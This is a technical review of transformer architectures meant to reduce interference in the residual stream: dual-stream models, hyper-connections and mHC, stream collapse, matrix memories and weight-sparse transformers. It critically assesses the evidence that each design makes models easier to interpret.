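The designers also removed or corrupted one stream at a time in trained models. The paper reports the effect of replacing a stream with random values as 28% in the text and 36% in a table, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The test would reveal little about separation anyway, because nearly every component reads the sum of the two streams, and removing either one changes that sum.

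In another test, they multiplied all attention scores by a factor of up to 16 without retraining the model. This makes each head concentrate on the position with the highest score. If two positions have scores of 1 and 0.5, they normally get 62% and 38% of the attention. With a factor of 16, the first gets 99.97%. The losses, again with a frozen token stream, were:

| Mixing in attention | Factor 1 | Factor 4 | Factor 16 | Increase from 1 to 16 |
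|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.16 | 20% |
| Kronecker | 1.84 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 16% |
| Independent | 1.87 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 27% |

The models still produced coherent text, which the designers take as a sign that the models learn discrete algorithms, in which a head picks out one token instead of blending several. But even the smallest increase in loss, 0.30 nats, lowers the typical probability of the right token by 26%, so the blending matters too.

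The test offers little evidence that separation makes a model more discrete. The dense version was nearly as robust as the Kronecker one, and the version with the most isolated heads was the least robust. The designers suggest that Kronecker mixing lets some heads compensate when others pick the wrong token. This would make the model more robust but harder to interpret, because compensation masks what each head does.

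### Evidence that the heads are easier to understand

The main evidence for interpretability is that heads specialise. The paper's specialisation score is the average of 1 − cos(aᵢ, aⱼ) over all pairs of heads, where aᵢ is the average attention pattern of head i. The score is 0 if all heads attend in the same way and 1 if no two patterns overlap. It rose from 0.42 with four heads to 0.85 with 16. However, it measures only how different the heads are, and heads can differ without any of them having a role that a person could describe.

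Pronoun resolution is a more meaningful test. In "Sarah and Tom went to the park. She played", a head that resolves pronouns should attend from "She" to "Sarah". In the model with independent attention, the best head attended most strongly to the right word in 48.3% of cases. The paper compares this with 25–30% for heads in a dense model.

The advantage nearly disappears in the comparison with an ordinary transformer. Kerce and Fox report that its best head reached 46.9%, and the difference is negligible in a test with 29 cases. A head's number within a layer is arbitrary, and two models can place the same function in different layers. It is therefore unsurprising that the ordinary transformer's heads in the same positions as the separated model's five best scored at most 13.1%, though Kerce and Fox emphasise this result. Two other differences are more informative. The separated model had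 12 heads that scored above 30%, against seven in the ordinary one, and its best heads were close together in the fourth and fifth layers, which might make them easier to find.

Kerce and Fox also tested whether heads keep attending to the same object when the word order changes. In "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", the pronoun should refer to the key even if the box comes first. On average, 42% of the heads they counted preferred the same object in both orders, compared with 19% in the ordinary transformer and 11% in the fully independent model. This is the best evidence that separation changes what the heads learn, but it comes from only three pairs of sentences.

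They then switched off the heads whose attention depended most on the order and measured how much the remaining preference for the right object changed. The change, expressed as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data), was −0.158 in the model with independent attention, −0.298 in the ordinary transformer and −0.672 in the fully independent model. In the abstract, they attribute −0.672 to "baselines", although it is the result for the fully independent model, which has the most separation.

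The small effect in the model with independent attention is also misleading, because that model had little preference to lose. Before the intervention, it gave the right object on average only 0.0058 more attention than the wrong one. Afterwards the difference was 0.0008, a fall of 86%. In the fully independent model, the difference fell from 0.0201 to 0.0068, or 66%. Measured this way, the supposedly modular model with independent attention lost more of its ability to pick the right object.

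None of these tests shows directly that a dual-stream model is easier to reverse-engineer than a standard transformer. Showing that would require giving people or automatic methods the same task in both models, such as finding the circuit that resolves a pronoun, and comparing how often they succeed. No one appears to have done this, and no independent group seems to have repeated the original tests.

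### Supervising every layer

A follow-up suggests that training matters more than the split. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, tries to make components compensate less for the removal of a head. Two small models with frozen token streams had the same architecture, but one also had to predict the next token from the stream after every layer. Its training loss was

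L = L₅ + 0.1 × Σ (ℓ + 1)/6 × Lₗ, for ℓ = 0 to 4

where Lₗ is the prediction loss after layer ℓ. This model settled on its final prediction within the first two layers for 26% of tokens, compared with 5% for the control.

Kerce then removed pairs of heads in the last layer from both models. The effects on the probability of the right answer were larger with supervision:

| Task | Test cases | With supervision | Control |
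|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a word's capitalisation | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% |
| Choosing a pronoun's gender | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% |
| Resolving pronouns that require general knowledge | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% |

Kerce describes the effects as 5 to 23 times larger. The factor of 23 comes from the last row, where the 95% confidence intervals of both effects include zero. The comparison also matches heads by number, but heads with the same number may have different functions in the two models. In the control, removing the pair that Kerce links to capitalisation lowered the gender score by 3.3%, more than removing the gender pair did in the supervised model. The control may therefore also have specialised heads, but in different places.

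Scaling the capitalisation heads up and down had about four times as much influence on the supervised model's output as on the control model's. The two streams can't explain this, since both models have them. In the architecture as Kerce defines it, the update is the same as in an ordinary transformer, because the values also come from x and both kinds of layer write to xₑ. A layer can erase the frozen token vector from x for the rest of the network by writing the vector's negative to xₑ.

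## Hyper-connections: several parallel streams instead of one

Hyper-connections give a transformer several residual streams at each position, and training sets how much each layer reads from and writes to each one. The dual-stream model instead fixes in advance which stream each layer writes to. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced hyper-connections in *Hyper-Connections* to improve training, not to make models easier to interpret. Most transformers normalise the input of each layer. This helps gradients reach the early layers, but the inputs of successive deep layers become very similar, so the later layers contribute less. Normalising after each layer reduces this problem but weakens the gradients. Zhu and colleagues wanted to avoid this trade-off by having networks learn the strength of each connection.

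### One update with two streams

A model with n streams of width d holds them as the rows of an n × d matrix X. Each attention or feed-forward layer F updates them as follows:

Xₗ₊₁ = H_res Xₗ + H_postᵀ F(H_pre Xₗ)

H_pre contains one read weight per stream, H_post one write weight per stream, and H_res is an n × n matrix that mixes the streams. Suppose there are two streams of width 2, holding (1, 0) and (0, 2):

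| Step | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read, H_pre X | 0.75 and 0.25 | (0.75, 0.5) |
| Apply the layer, F | – | (1, −1), for example |
| Write, H_postᵀ F | 1 and 0.2 | (1, −1) for stream 1, (0.2, −0.2) for stream 2 |
| Mix, H_res X | 0.9 of the same stream, 0.1 of the other | (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 1.8) |
| Add the last two rows | – | (1.9, −0.8) and (0.3, 1.6) |

The layer still receives and returns a single vector of width d, so the extra streams add little computation. In a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo, using four streams increased computation per token from 13.36 to 13.38 billion operations. The weights can be the same for every token, or the model can compute them from the current contents of the streams, which worked better with four streams.

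Every stream starts as a copy of the token vector. Before training, H_res is the identity, each layer reads one stream and writes equally to all of them, and the network computes the same function as an ordinary transformer. At the end, the model adds the streams and passes the sum to the output matrix.

### Why the mixing matrix is doubly stochastic

An early output passes through the mixing matrix of every later layer, so its size depends on the product of those matrices. If each one enlarged the signal by 10%, 84 of them would enlarge it about 3,000 times. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports peaks of about that size in a 27-billion-parameter model with unconstrained hyper-connections, and the model's loss also jumped partway through training.

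Their remedy, developed at DeepSeek, is manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. It requires H_res to be doubly stochastic, which means that no entry is negative and every row and every column sums to 1. The mixing matrix in the example meets this condition:

H_res = [0.9 0.1; 0.1 0.9]

Each row sums to 1, so mixing replaces every stream with a weighted average of the old ones, which can't be longer than the longest of them. Each column also sums to 1, so mixing doesn't change the sum of the streams, which stays at (1, 2) in the example. The column sums also limit how much the gradients can grow, because gradients pass through the same matrices in reverse. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so these limits hold at any depth.

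To obtain such a matrix, mHC makes all entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is only approximately doubly stochastic, and the largest amplification in the 27-billion-parameter model was about 1.6 instead of 1. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) avoids the approximation by taking weighted averages of matrices that only reorder the streams. The matrix above, for example, is 0.9 times the identity plus 0.1 times the matrix that swaps the two streams.

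### Gains and adoption

Several groups have compared four streams with one. Besides the two original teams, they include the developers of *xHC* (2026), a design for larger numbers of streams, and Alibaba's Qwen Team, in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The improvements are remarkably similar:

| Source | Model | Reduction in loss with four streams (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 0.030 |
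| Zhu and colleagues | OLMo, 7 billion | 0.022 |
| *xHC* | 2.5 billion | 0.025 |
| Qwen Team | 25 billion | 0.023 |
| Xie and colleagues | 27 billion | 0.021 |

The first two rows are for unconstrained hyper-connections and the others for mHC. A reduction of 0.02 to 0.03 nats raises the typical probability of the right token by only 2–3%, but the benefit on some tests was larger. In the 27-billion-parameter model, mHC raised the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 43.8 to 51.0. Unconstrained hyper-connections reached 48.9, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the constraint.

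Using more than four streams helps only a little. In the smaller OLMo model, one stream with learned weights did slightly worse than an ordinary residual stream, four reduced the loss by 0.030, and eight by 0.033. *xHC* found that going from four to 16 streams with mHC reduced the loss by only another 0.006 nats. A redesigned version that keeps only some of the 16 streams active reduced it by 0.021, so the limit depends partly on how the model uses the streams.

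The main overhead is moving data. With four streams, a straightforward implementation transfers about 11 times as many numbers to and from memory for each residual update as an ordinary transformer. Xie and colleagues reduced the overhead to 6.7% of training time by combining operations and recomputing some intermediate values.

By late 2026, several large models used parallel streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two released models with mHC, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, with 770 billion parameters, has four streams and "identity hyper-connections", which apparently leave out the mixing. The Qwen Team's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has four streams and no mixing.

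These choices seem to conflict with an experiment in which Xie and colleagues found mixing to be the most valuable part. A learned H_res alone reduced the loss by 0.022 nats, and adding learned read and write weights increased the reduction to only 0.027. But they did not test learned reads and writes without mixing, which might have achieved much of the same gain. The Qwen Team tested this and found that mixing added no significant improvement once the reads and writes were flexible enough.

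### What several streams can keep apart

Four streams would give GPT-2 small 3,072 coordinates for its 46,080 output directions, or 15 directions per coordinate instead of 60. But H_pre combines the four streams into a single vector of width 768 before any layer reads them, so the extra streams reduce interference only if the read weights remove or shrink the outputs that a layer doesn't need.

Suppose component A writes 2u to the first stream and component B writes v to the second, where u and v are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.3. In an ordinary stream, a head reading along u would get 2.3 instead of 2, an error of 15%. With read weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it gets 1.8 from A and 0.03 from B, an error of less than 2%. But the queries, keys and values of all the heads in a layer share the same read weights. If another head in that layer reads along v to get B's output, it gets 0.1 from B and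 0.54 from A. The interference is more than five times the signal, compared with 60% of the signal in an ordinary stream.

The Qwen Team's design relaxes this restriction by giving each coordinate of each stream its own read weight. Different heads could then favour different streams to some extent, although each layer still receives only one vector of the usual width. Finer read weights improved the model, but equally fine write weights made almost no difference.

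The output matrix benefits even less. Averaging the mHC update over the streams gives

x̄ₗ₊₁ = x̄ₗ + w̄ F(H_pre Xₗ)

where x̄ is the average stream and w̄ is the average write weight. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proves that this average behaves exactly like an ordinary residual network. If the model adds its streams together at the end, as Zhu and colleagues' models do, the output matrix therefore reads a sum of all the outputs in d coordinates, much as before. Only the relative sizes of the outputs can differ.

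The constraint also affects how a model can erase a token vector. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model with four unconstrained streams, the learned weights passed the token vector to most layers but almost removed it from the final sum. Exactly doubly stochastic matrices can't do this, because mixing with them never changes the sum of the streams. To remove the token vector, a layer has to write its negative, as in an ordinary transformer.

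### Collapse into one stream

Trained models may not use their streams to separate outputs. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) studied four-stream language models in two sizes, medium (about 120 million parameters) and large (about 360 million). In the medium model, one stream soon supplied most of what the layers read and received most of what they wrote. Its vectors also became much longer than those in the other streams.

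They then looked for features with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that reconstructs all four streams from the same set of active units. Each unit has a separate output direction for each stream, and they assigned it to the stream with the longest direction. From the fifth layer on, most units belonged to the dominant stream. But a stream with longer vectors needs longer directions to reconstruct it, so unless they rescaled the streams first, this count partly repeats the measurement of length and is weaker evidence than it seems.

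The collapse may occur because the streams start as identical copies, so a small early advantage can grow. A stream that receives more writes has a longer vector and contributes more to later reads, which makes training more likely to increase its use.

The mixing matrices were mostly close to the identity after the first layers. To test whether they mattered, Alimaskina and colleagues trained models in which H_res was the identity except in every sixth layer. On held-out text from the training source, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell slightly in the medium model, from 26.22 to 25.93, and rose from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. On C4, a different collection of web text, the large model got worse, from 50.95 to 55.15. But those models used mHC-lite, and the same test with standard mHC gave an improvement from 55.39 to 51.38. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest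 that the C4 results are noisy.

The collapse was reduced when the model multiplied each stream's initial copy of the token vector by its own learned vector, initially close to all ones, instead of giving every stream an identical copy. The streams' lengths became more even, and perplexity in the medium model fell from 26.22 to 25.65, a reduction in loss of 0.022 nats. That is about as much as the models in the table gained from having four streams instead of one. However, streams that are used more evenly aren't necessarily separate, because they can still carry much the same information.

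### Removing and restoring streams

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested for such duplication in a 781-million-parameter mHC model with four streams. They set two streams to zero at a given layer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then restored one of the two and measured how much of the change this reversed. They kept the read, write and mixing weights fixed throughout.

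Averaged over layers, restoring one stream undid between 58% and 84% of the damage:

| Pair of streams | Restoring the first | Restoring the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% | 143% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% | 155% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% | 138% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% | 140% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% | 149% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% | 144% |

If the damage from losing two streams were the sum of the damage from losing each one, the recoveries from restoring each stream would add up to 100%. The sum is higher for every pair, which suggests that each stream can partly replace the other. Peng and colleagues measure damage by KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small disturbance. Losing two identical contributions would therefore do four times as much damage as losing one. Restoring either one would undo 75% of the damage, so the two recoveries would add up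 to 150%, close to the observed values.

That comparison is rough because removing half the streams could push later layers so far from their usual inputs that the damage more than doubles, even if the streams hold different information. The results also may not apply to more capable models, because only 65 of 21,919 factual test prompts passed a check that the model could complete them correctly.

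Stream 1 was the least useful of the four. In the middle layers, the streams formed two groups with similar representations, and this division faded towards the final layers. Similarity didn't reliably predict whether one stream could replace another, so Peng and colleagues recommend testing this by intervention.

### A large model uses its streams more fully

Stream collapse doesn't seem to occur in the same form at larger scale. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the 284-billion-parameter model, which has 43 layers and four streams of width 4,096. They measured how many streams each read or write effectively used:

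effective streams = 1/Σpᵢ²

where pᵢ is stream i's share of the total weight. Four equal shares give 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 1.9. The average was 2.0 for reads and 1.8 for writes.

Streams 0 and 1 accounted for most reads in the first half of the network, and streams 2 and 3 for most reads in the second. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the three largest read weights for each token at every layer, perplexity on C4 rose by 2.4%. When they kept only two, it rose by 12%. Restricting writes to two streams raised perplexity by a similar amount and lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 96% to 58%. The model needs more than two streams even though a typical layer relies mainly on about two.

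Again, mixing mattered mostly in the early layers. Replacing the mixing matrices in the first half of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the identity raised perplexity by 41%, compared with 1.9% for the second half. This is consistent with the small effect in Alimaskina and colleagues' models, which trained with the identity from the start and could adapt to it, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash could not. Replacing each early matrix with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by only 0.2%, so adjusting the mixing to each token makes little difference.

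After the first layer, vectors in different streams had an average cosine of 0.40. They were not copies, but they were much more similar than random vectors of this width, which would typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Some shared content is expected because the model writes each output to several streams with positive weights. Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether a layer can recover one component's output more accurately than it could from an ordinary stream, so their results do not show that the streams reduce interference.

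### Different objectives for different streams

Separate roles might emerge more reliably if training explicitly rewarded them. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, tested this in a search model. They added two or four streams to ModernBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into vectors, and trained it to match questions to documents in two ways, by the important words they share and by comparing their meanings.

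In the specialised version, each objective used half of the final streams. In the control, both used the average of all the streams. Specialisation improved search results, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant documents near the top:

| Model and streams | Control | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| Base, two streams | 0.431 | 0.449 |
| Base, four streams | 0.441 | 0.453 |
| Large, two streams | 0.457 | 0.467 |
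| Large, four streams | 0.457 | 0.475 |

The streams specialised only near the end of the network. Through most of the base model's 22 layers, the specialised and control versions behaved alike. In the last layers, the cosine similarity between streams with different objectives fell to about 0.3, while the control's streams remained very similar. Each objective's gradients also became concentrated on its own streams. This makes sense because the objectives apply only to the final streams, and earlier layers can do work useful for both.

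With four streams, the two assigned to the same objective remained almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99, so the model did not use them to store different information. Some information also still passed between objectives in the last layers, where the feed-forward layers read mainly from the word-matching streams and wrote mainly to the meaning-matching ones.

Agarwal and colleagues fixed all the mixing matrices at the identity and retrained the four-stream base model. Specialisation then improved the score by 0.013, compared with 0.012 with learned mixing, so the read and write weights were enough to produce the benefit. The researchers did not test whether the specialised model's components were easier to identify. Both objectives concerned search, so it is unclear whether a language model could divide its work in the same way.

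### Matrix memories and individual access to earlier outputs

The Residual Matrix Transformer, which Mak and Flanigan introduced in 2025, enlarges the stream in a different way. Xie and colleagues describe it as replacing the residual vector with an outer-product memory matrix. In such a memory, each stored vector v has a key k, and storing it adds the matrix kvᵀ. Reading with a key r gives

rᵀM = Σᵢ (r · kᵢ)vᵢᵀ

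If the keys are perpendicular unit vectors, reading with one key returns exactly the vector stored under it. If two keys have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the result also contains 0.3 times the other vector. The interference now depends on the overlap between keys, even if the stored vectors point in the same direction.

Hyper-connections follow the same formula. H_postᵀF is an outer product whose key is the write weights, H_post, and H_pre is the key used for reading. With four streams, at most four keys can be mutually perpendicular. Because mHC allows only positive read and write weights, its keys can't be exactly perpendicular. A matrix with more rows allows more mutually perpendicular keys, but the model would still have to learn to use them. No one appears to have measured interference in the Residual Matrix Transformer or tested whether its components are easier to interpret.

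Other designs let a layer weight earlier outputs individually. DenseFormer (Pagliardini et al., 2024) does this with learned weights that are the same for every token. The Kimi Team's Attention Residuals compute separate weights for each token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that Attention Residuals address dilution, in which each output becomes a smaller share of the stream as the total grows.

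In the full version, each attention or feed-forward layer appends its output to a list, much as a disentangled transformer appends it to the stream. A later layer has a learned query vector q and computes its input as

x = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where αⱼ is proportional to exp(q · v̂ⱼ)

Here vⱼ is an earlier output (or the token vector), v̂ⱼ is its normalised version, and the weights αⱼ sum to one. All the heads in a layer read this one sum, so heads that need different outputs face the same trade-off as with hyper-connections. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) eases this trade-off by computing several independent sets of weights.

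*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) calculates that a simple version of keeping every layer's output would triple the memory needed for saved activations during training. Its model instead adds outputs together in blocks, as Kimi K3 does, and each of its blocks contains eight attention or feed-forward layers.

The Qwen Team compared these designs in a model with 28 attention and 28 feed-forward layers:

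| Design | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 1.789 |
| Attention Residuals, blocks of four | 1.773 |
| Attention Residuals, blocks of two | 1.770 |
| Attention Residuals, every output separate | 1.762 |
| Qwen's four streams | 1.762 |

The loss falls as the blocks become smaller, so access to individual earlier outputs is useful. But four streams did equally well without storing every output separately. The comparison doesn't show how much of either gain comes from less interference, since both designs also change how strongly each layer influences later ones and how gradients reach it. The Qwen Team also found that a gate on each layer's input lowered the loss of Attention Residuals by another 0.004 to 0.005 nats, so details unrelated to separation can matter.

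These designs do make it easier to trace how much each earlier output contributes to a layer's input. In Attention Residuals, the weights show this directly for each output or block of outputs. The Qwen Team can calculate similar contributions exactly because, without mixing between streams, each stream is a plain sum of what the layers wrote to it. In Zhu and colleagues' model, a similar calculation showed that layers relied mostly on outputs from just before them and on a few from the earliest layers. Such weights show how much of an output reaches a layer, but not which of its features the layer uses or how much those features overlap with others. No one appears to have measured interference in DenseFormer or Attention Residuals either.

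## Weight-sparse transformers: one stream, few connections

Hyper-connections and the dual-stream model add streams to the transformer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead kept a single residual stream and removed most of the connections to it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron or head can read from and write to only a few of the stream's coordinates.

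### Training with most weights at zero

After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The model starts dense, and the share of weights they keep falls steadily to its target over the first half of training. The optimiser still computes an update for every weight, so a zeroed weight can return if its update makes it large enough to keep.

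Most of their models have eight layers, a stream of 2,048 coordinates and heads of only 16 coordinates, and are trained on Python code. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the values at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes. A dense table supplies how often one token follows another, so the few remaining weights don't have to store this information.

The usual normalisation would undo some of this sparsity, because subtracting the mean turns zeros into other numbers. Gao and colleagues use a version that only divides by the vector's size, so zeros stay zero.

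### Why most virtual weights disappear

A virtual weight is exactly zero if the later component reads none of the coordinates that the earlier one writes. The table shows three ways to store three features, each read along the direction in which it is written:

| Stream | Directions of the features | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two coordinates, dense | (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2), (−1/2, −√3/2) | [1 −0.5 −0.5; −0.5 1 −0.5; −0.5 −0.5 1] |
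| Two coordinates, sparse | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | [1 0 0; 0 1 −1; 0 −1 1] |
| Three coordinates, sparse | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | [1 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1] |

The toy network's dense arrangement has six unwanted weights. Using sparse directions in the same two coordinates makes four of them zero, but features 2 and 3 then cancel completely when both are active. Adding a third coordinate removes the interference without adding any nonzero weights. Sparse weights therefore help most when the stream is also wider, and Gao and colleagues can widen it while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed.

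The same holds at realistic widths. Suppose a stream has 4,096 coordinates and each component reads eight of them and writes eight, chosen at random. Only about one pair in 64 shares a coordinate, and those pairs typically have a cosine of magnitude 0.125. In an equally wide dense stream, every pair overlaps, typically with a cosine of magnitude 0.016. The average squared overlap is 1/4,096 in both cases, so random sparsity concentrates the overlap in a few pairs without reducing the total. But a person can list the overlapping pairs, and training can presumably correct them more easily because each one has a noticeable effect.

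Sparse weights guarantee few interactions, but they don't rule out interference, because two components can still use the same coordinate for different purposes. A short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, nevertheless recommends sparse weights as a simple way to make sure that interactions are sparse and "have no interference weights".

### Extracting a circuit

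Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations of Python code. For example, it has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, or decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two.

To find the part of a model that performs a task, they attach an on–off switch to every node. A node is a neuron, one coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values, or a layer's access to one stream coordinate. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value on the training data. They then train the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. Since an on–off switch has no useful gradient, they use the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The target is a task loss of 0.15 nats, or a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. The size of the resulting circuit is the number of edges (nonzero weights) between the remaining nodes.

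When a sparse model and a dense model had the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Freezing only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task.

Making a model sparser without changing its size shrank its circuits but raised its loss. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduced both circuit size and loss. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

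Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. This is a far bigger drawback than the few per cent of extra loss in the Dual-Stream Transformer. Part of the reason is that current hardware is much faster at dense arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units, which can skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train frontier models this way.

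### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. Its main parts are two neurons in the first feed-forward layer and one attention head in a later layer:

| Component | Reads | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | Opening quotation mark | Makes coordinate 985 positive for both kinds of mark |
| Second neuron | Opening quotation mark | Makes coordinate 460 positive for a double mark and negative for a single one |
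| Head 82 | Coordinate 985 as key, 460 as value | Favours the matching closing mark |

At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark, where coordinate 985 is large, and copies the value of coordinate 460. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

The two neurons and the two head channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. Someone could plausibly inspect all 41 without knowing the task in advance. In a dense model with 2,048 coordinates, the same four units would have 16,384 edges. The components of other circuits have more edges than these four units. For example, the circuit that counts brackets uses six channels with 283 edges, plus further components with 1,217.

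The bracket circuit also shows that coordinates remain shared. An opening bracket writes to coordinates 759, 826 and 1711. A head in layer 2 averages this signal over the text so far and writes the result, which measures how deeply the list is nested, to coordinate 1249. A head in layer 4 responds only when that value is high enough, and writes to coordinate 1079, which favours two closing brackets. Layer 3 also writes to coordinate 1249. To test whether it was adding something unrelated, Gao and colleagues replaced its output there with a multiple of layer 2's output plus a constant. This raised the loss by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 when they set the output to zero. Layer 3 therefore mostly amplifies the existing signal, which is harmless.

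### Circuits that misrepresent the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the method with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three language tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, which was to tell questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models did, and by less. But the circuits often worked differently from the models they came from:

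- Drori invented a meaningless task in which the right continuation was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The sensible version, choosing "she" or "he", took about ten nodes.
- In one model, a head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token, and still worked because the remaining value nodes responded almost only to names.
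- One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit.
- In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned a model on sentences whose two names had different genders, so choosing the opposite gender to the second name worked equally well. The full model was right 81% of the time even when the genders matched. Of 77 successful pruning runs, many found a circuit that was almost always wrong on those sentences.

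Normalisation explains part of this. It amplifies what remains after pruning, as it does when researchers remove a single head, so a few weak signals can determine the answer. When Drori fixed the normalisation scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another.

Drori set unused nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues freeze them at their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later acknowledged that averages might have been more faithful, though the pronoun task would have needed about 100 more nodes. One commenter, who refers to "our experiments", had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, but called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp". Another had seen similar problems when pruning other kinds of networks. If the method can choose which nodes to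 remove, it can find removals whose effects cancel. This commenter suggests having an adversary choose which unused nodes to remove, so that a circuit passes only if it works whatever the rest of the model does.

The criticism weakens the 16-fold comparison, which depends entirely on pruning, more than it weakens the circuits that Gao and colleagues checked by hand. Their account of bracket counting predicts that the full model will fail on long lists. Because the head averages over all tokens, two opening brackets give a signal of 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The unpruned model did start to close long nested lists with a single bracket, and its errors tracked the value of coordinate 1249. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the failure alone doesn't identify the circuit, but the link to that coordinate supports it. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits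 fall short of full faithfulness.

Drori's results concern pruning and don't show whether sparse training itself makes models more interpretable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this without extracting any circuits. They removed one feed-forward weight at a time and recorded where in ordinary text the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". The rule passed if it covered at most half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

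On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed reliably. The figure was 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in its dense counterpart, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another dense model. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because both were trained on the same stories. The ranking also held among weights with similar effects on the loss, so it doesn't just reflect the larger effect of each weight in a sparse model. Most of the nonzero weights still failed, but the rules could describe only nearby tokens, so they would miss a weight that responds to meaning.

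### Sparse connections in a copy of a trained model

Because sparse training takes too much compute for large models, Gao and colleagues tried using sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and feed-forward layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

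Drori's *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* make the virtual weights sparse directly. Sparse dictionaries imitate the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, and a learned mask of zeros and ones sets which units can affect which later ones. A penalty pushes most of the mask to zero during training, so the units can adapt to having few connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* removes virtual weights only after training.

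During training, the dictionaries run in two ways. In the first, each dictionary takes the original model's activations as input, which keeps it close to that model's computation. In the second, it receives only what earlier units send through the mask, but still uses the original model's attention patterns and normalisation scales, as attribution graphs do.

Drori tested this on the six-layer Pythia-70m. In a version where a typical active unit had about 100 connections, many units and connections made sense, such as a unit that responded to capitalised words after "of". But Drori doubted that this gave much more insight than reading the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries, and expected clear benefits only below about 20 connections. Many units never became active, and the reconstruction was poor even without a mask because errors built up from layer to layer.

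As in the one-layer model, some of the remaining connections result from the choice of units, such as separate connections to "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" where a single "animal" unit would do. Memory is another obstacle, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of units.

### The stream or the neurons

Almost every weight in a transformer's layers reads from the stream or writes to it, so making these weights sparse changes the stream and also limits what each neuron can detect and what each head can copy. Gao and colleagues' models also have unusually small heads and restricted activity, and both may make the models easier to interpret.

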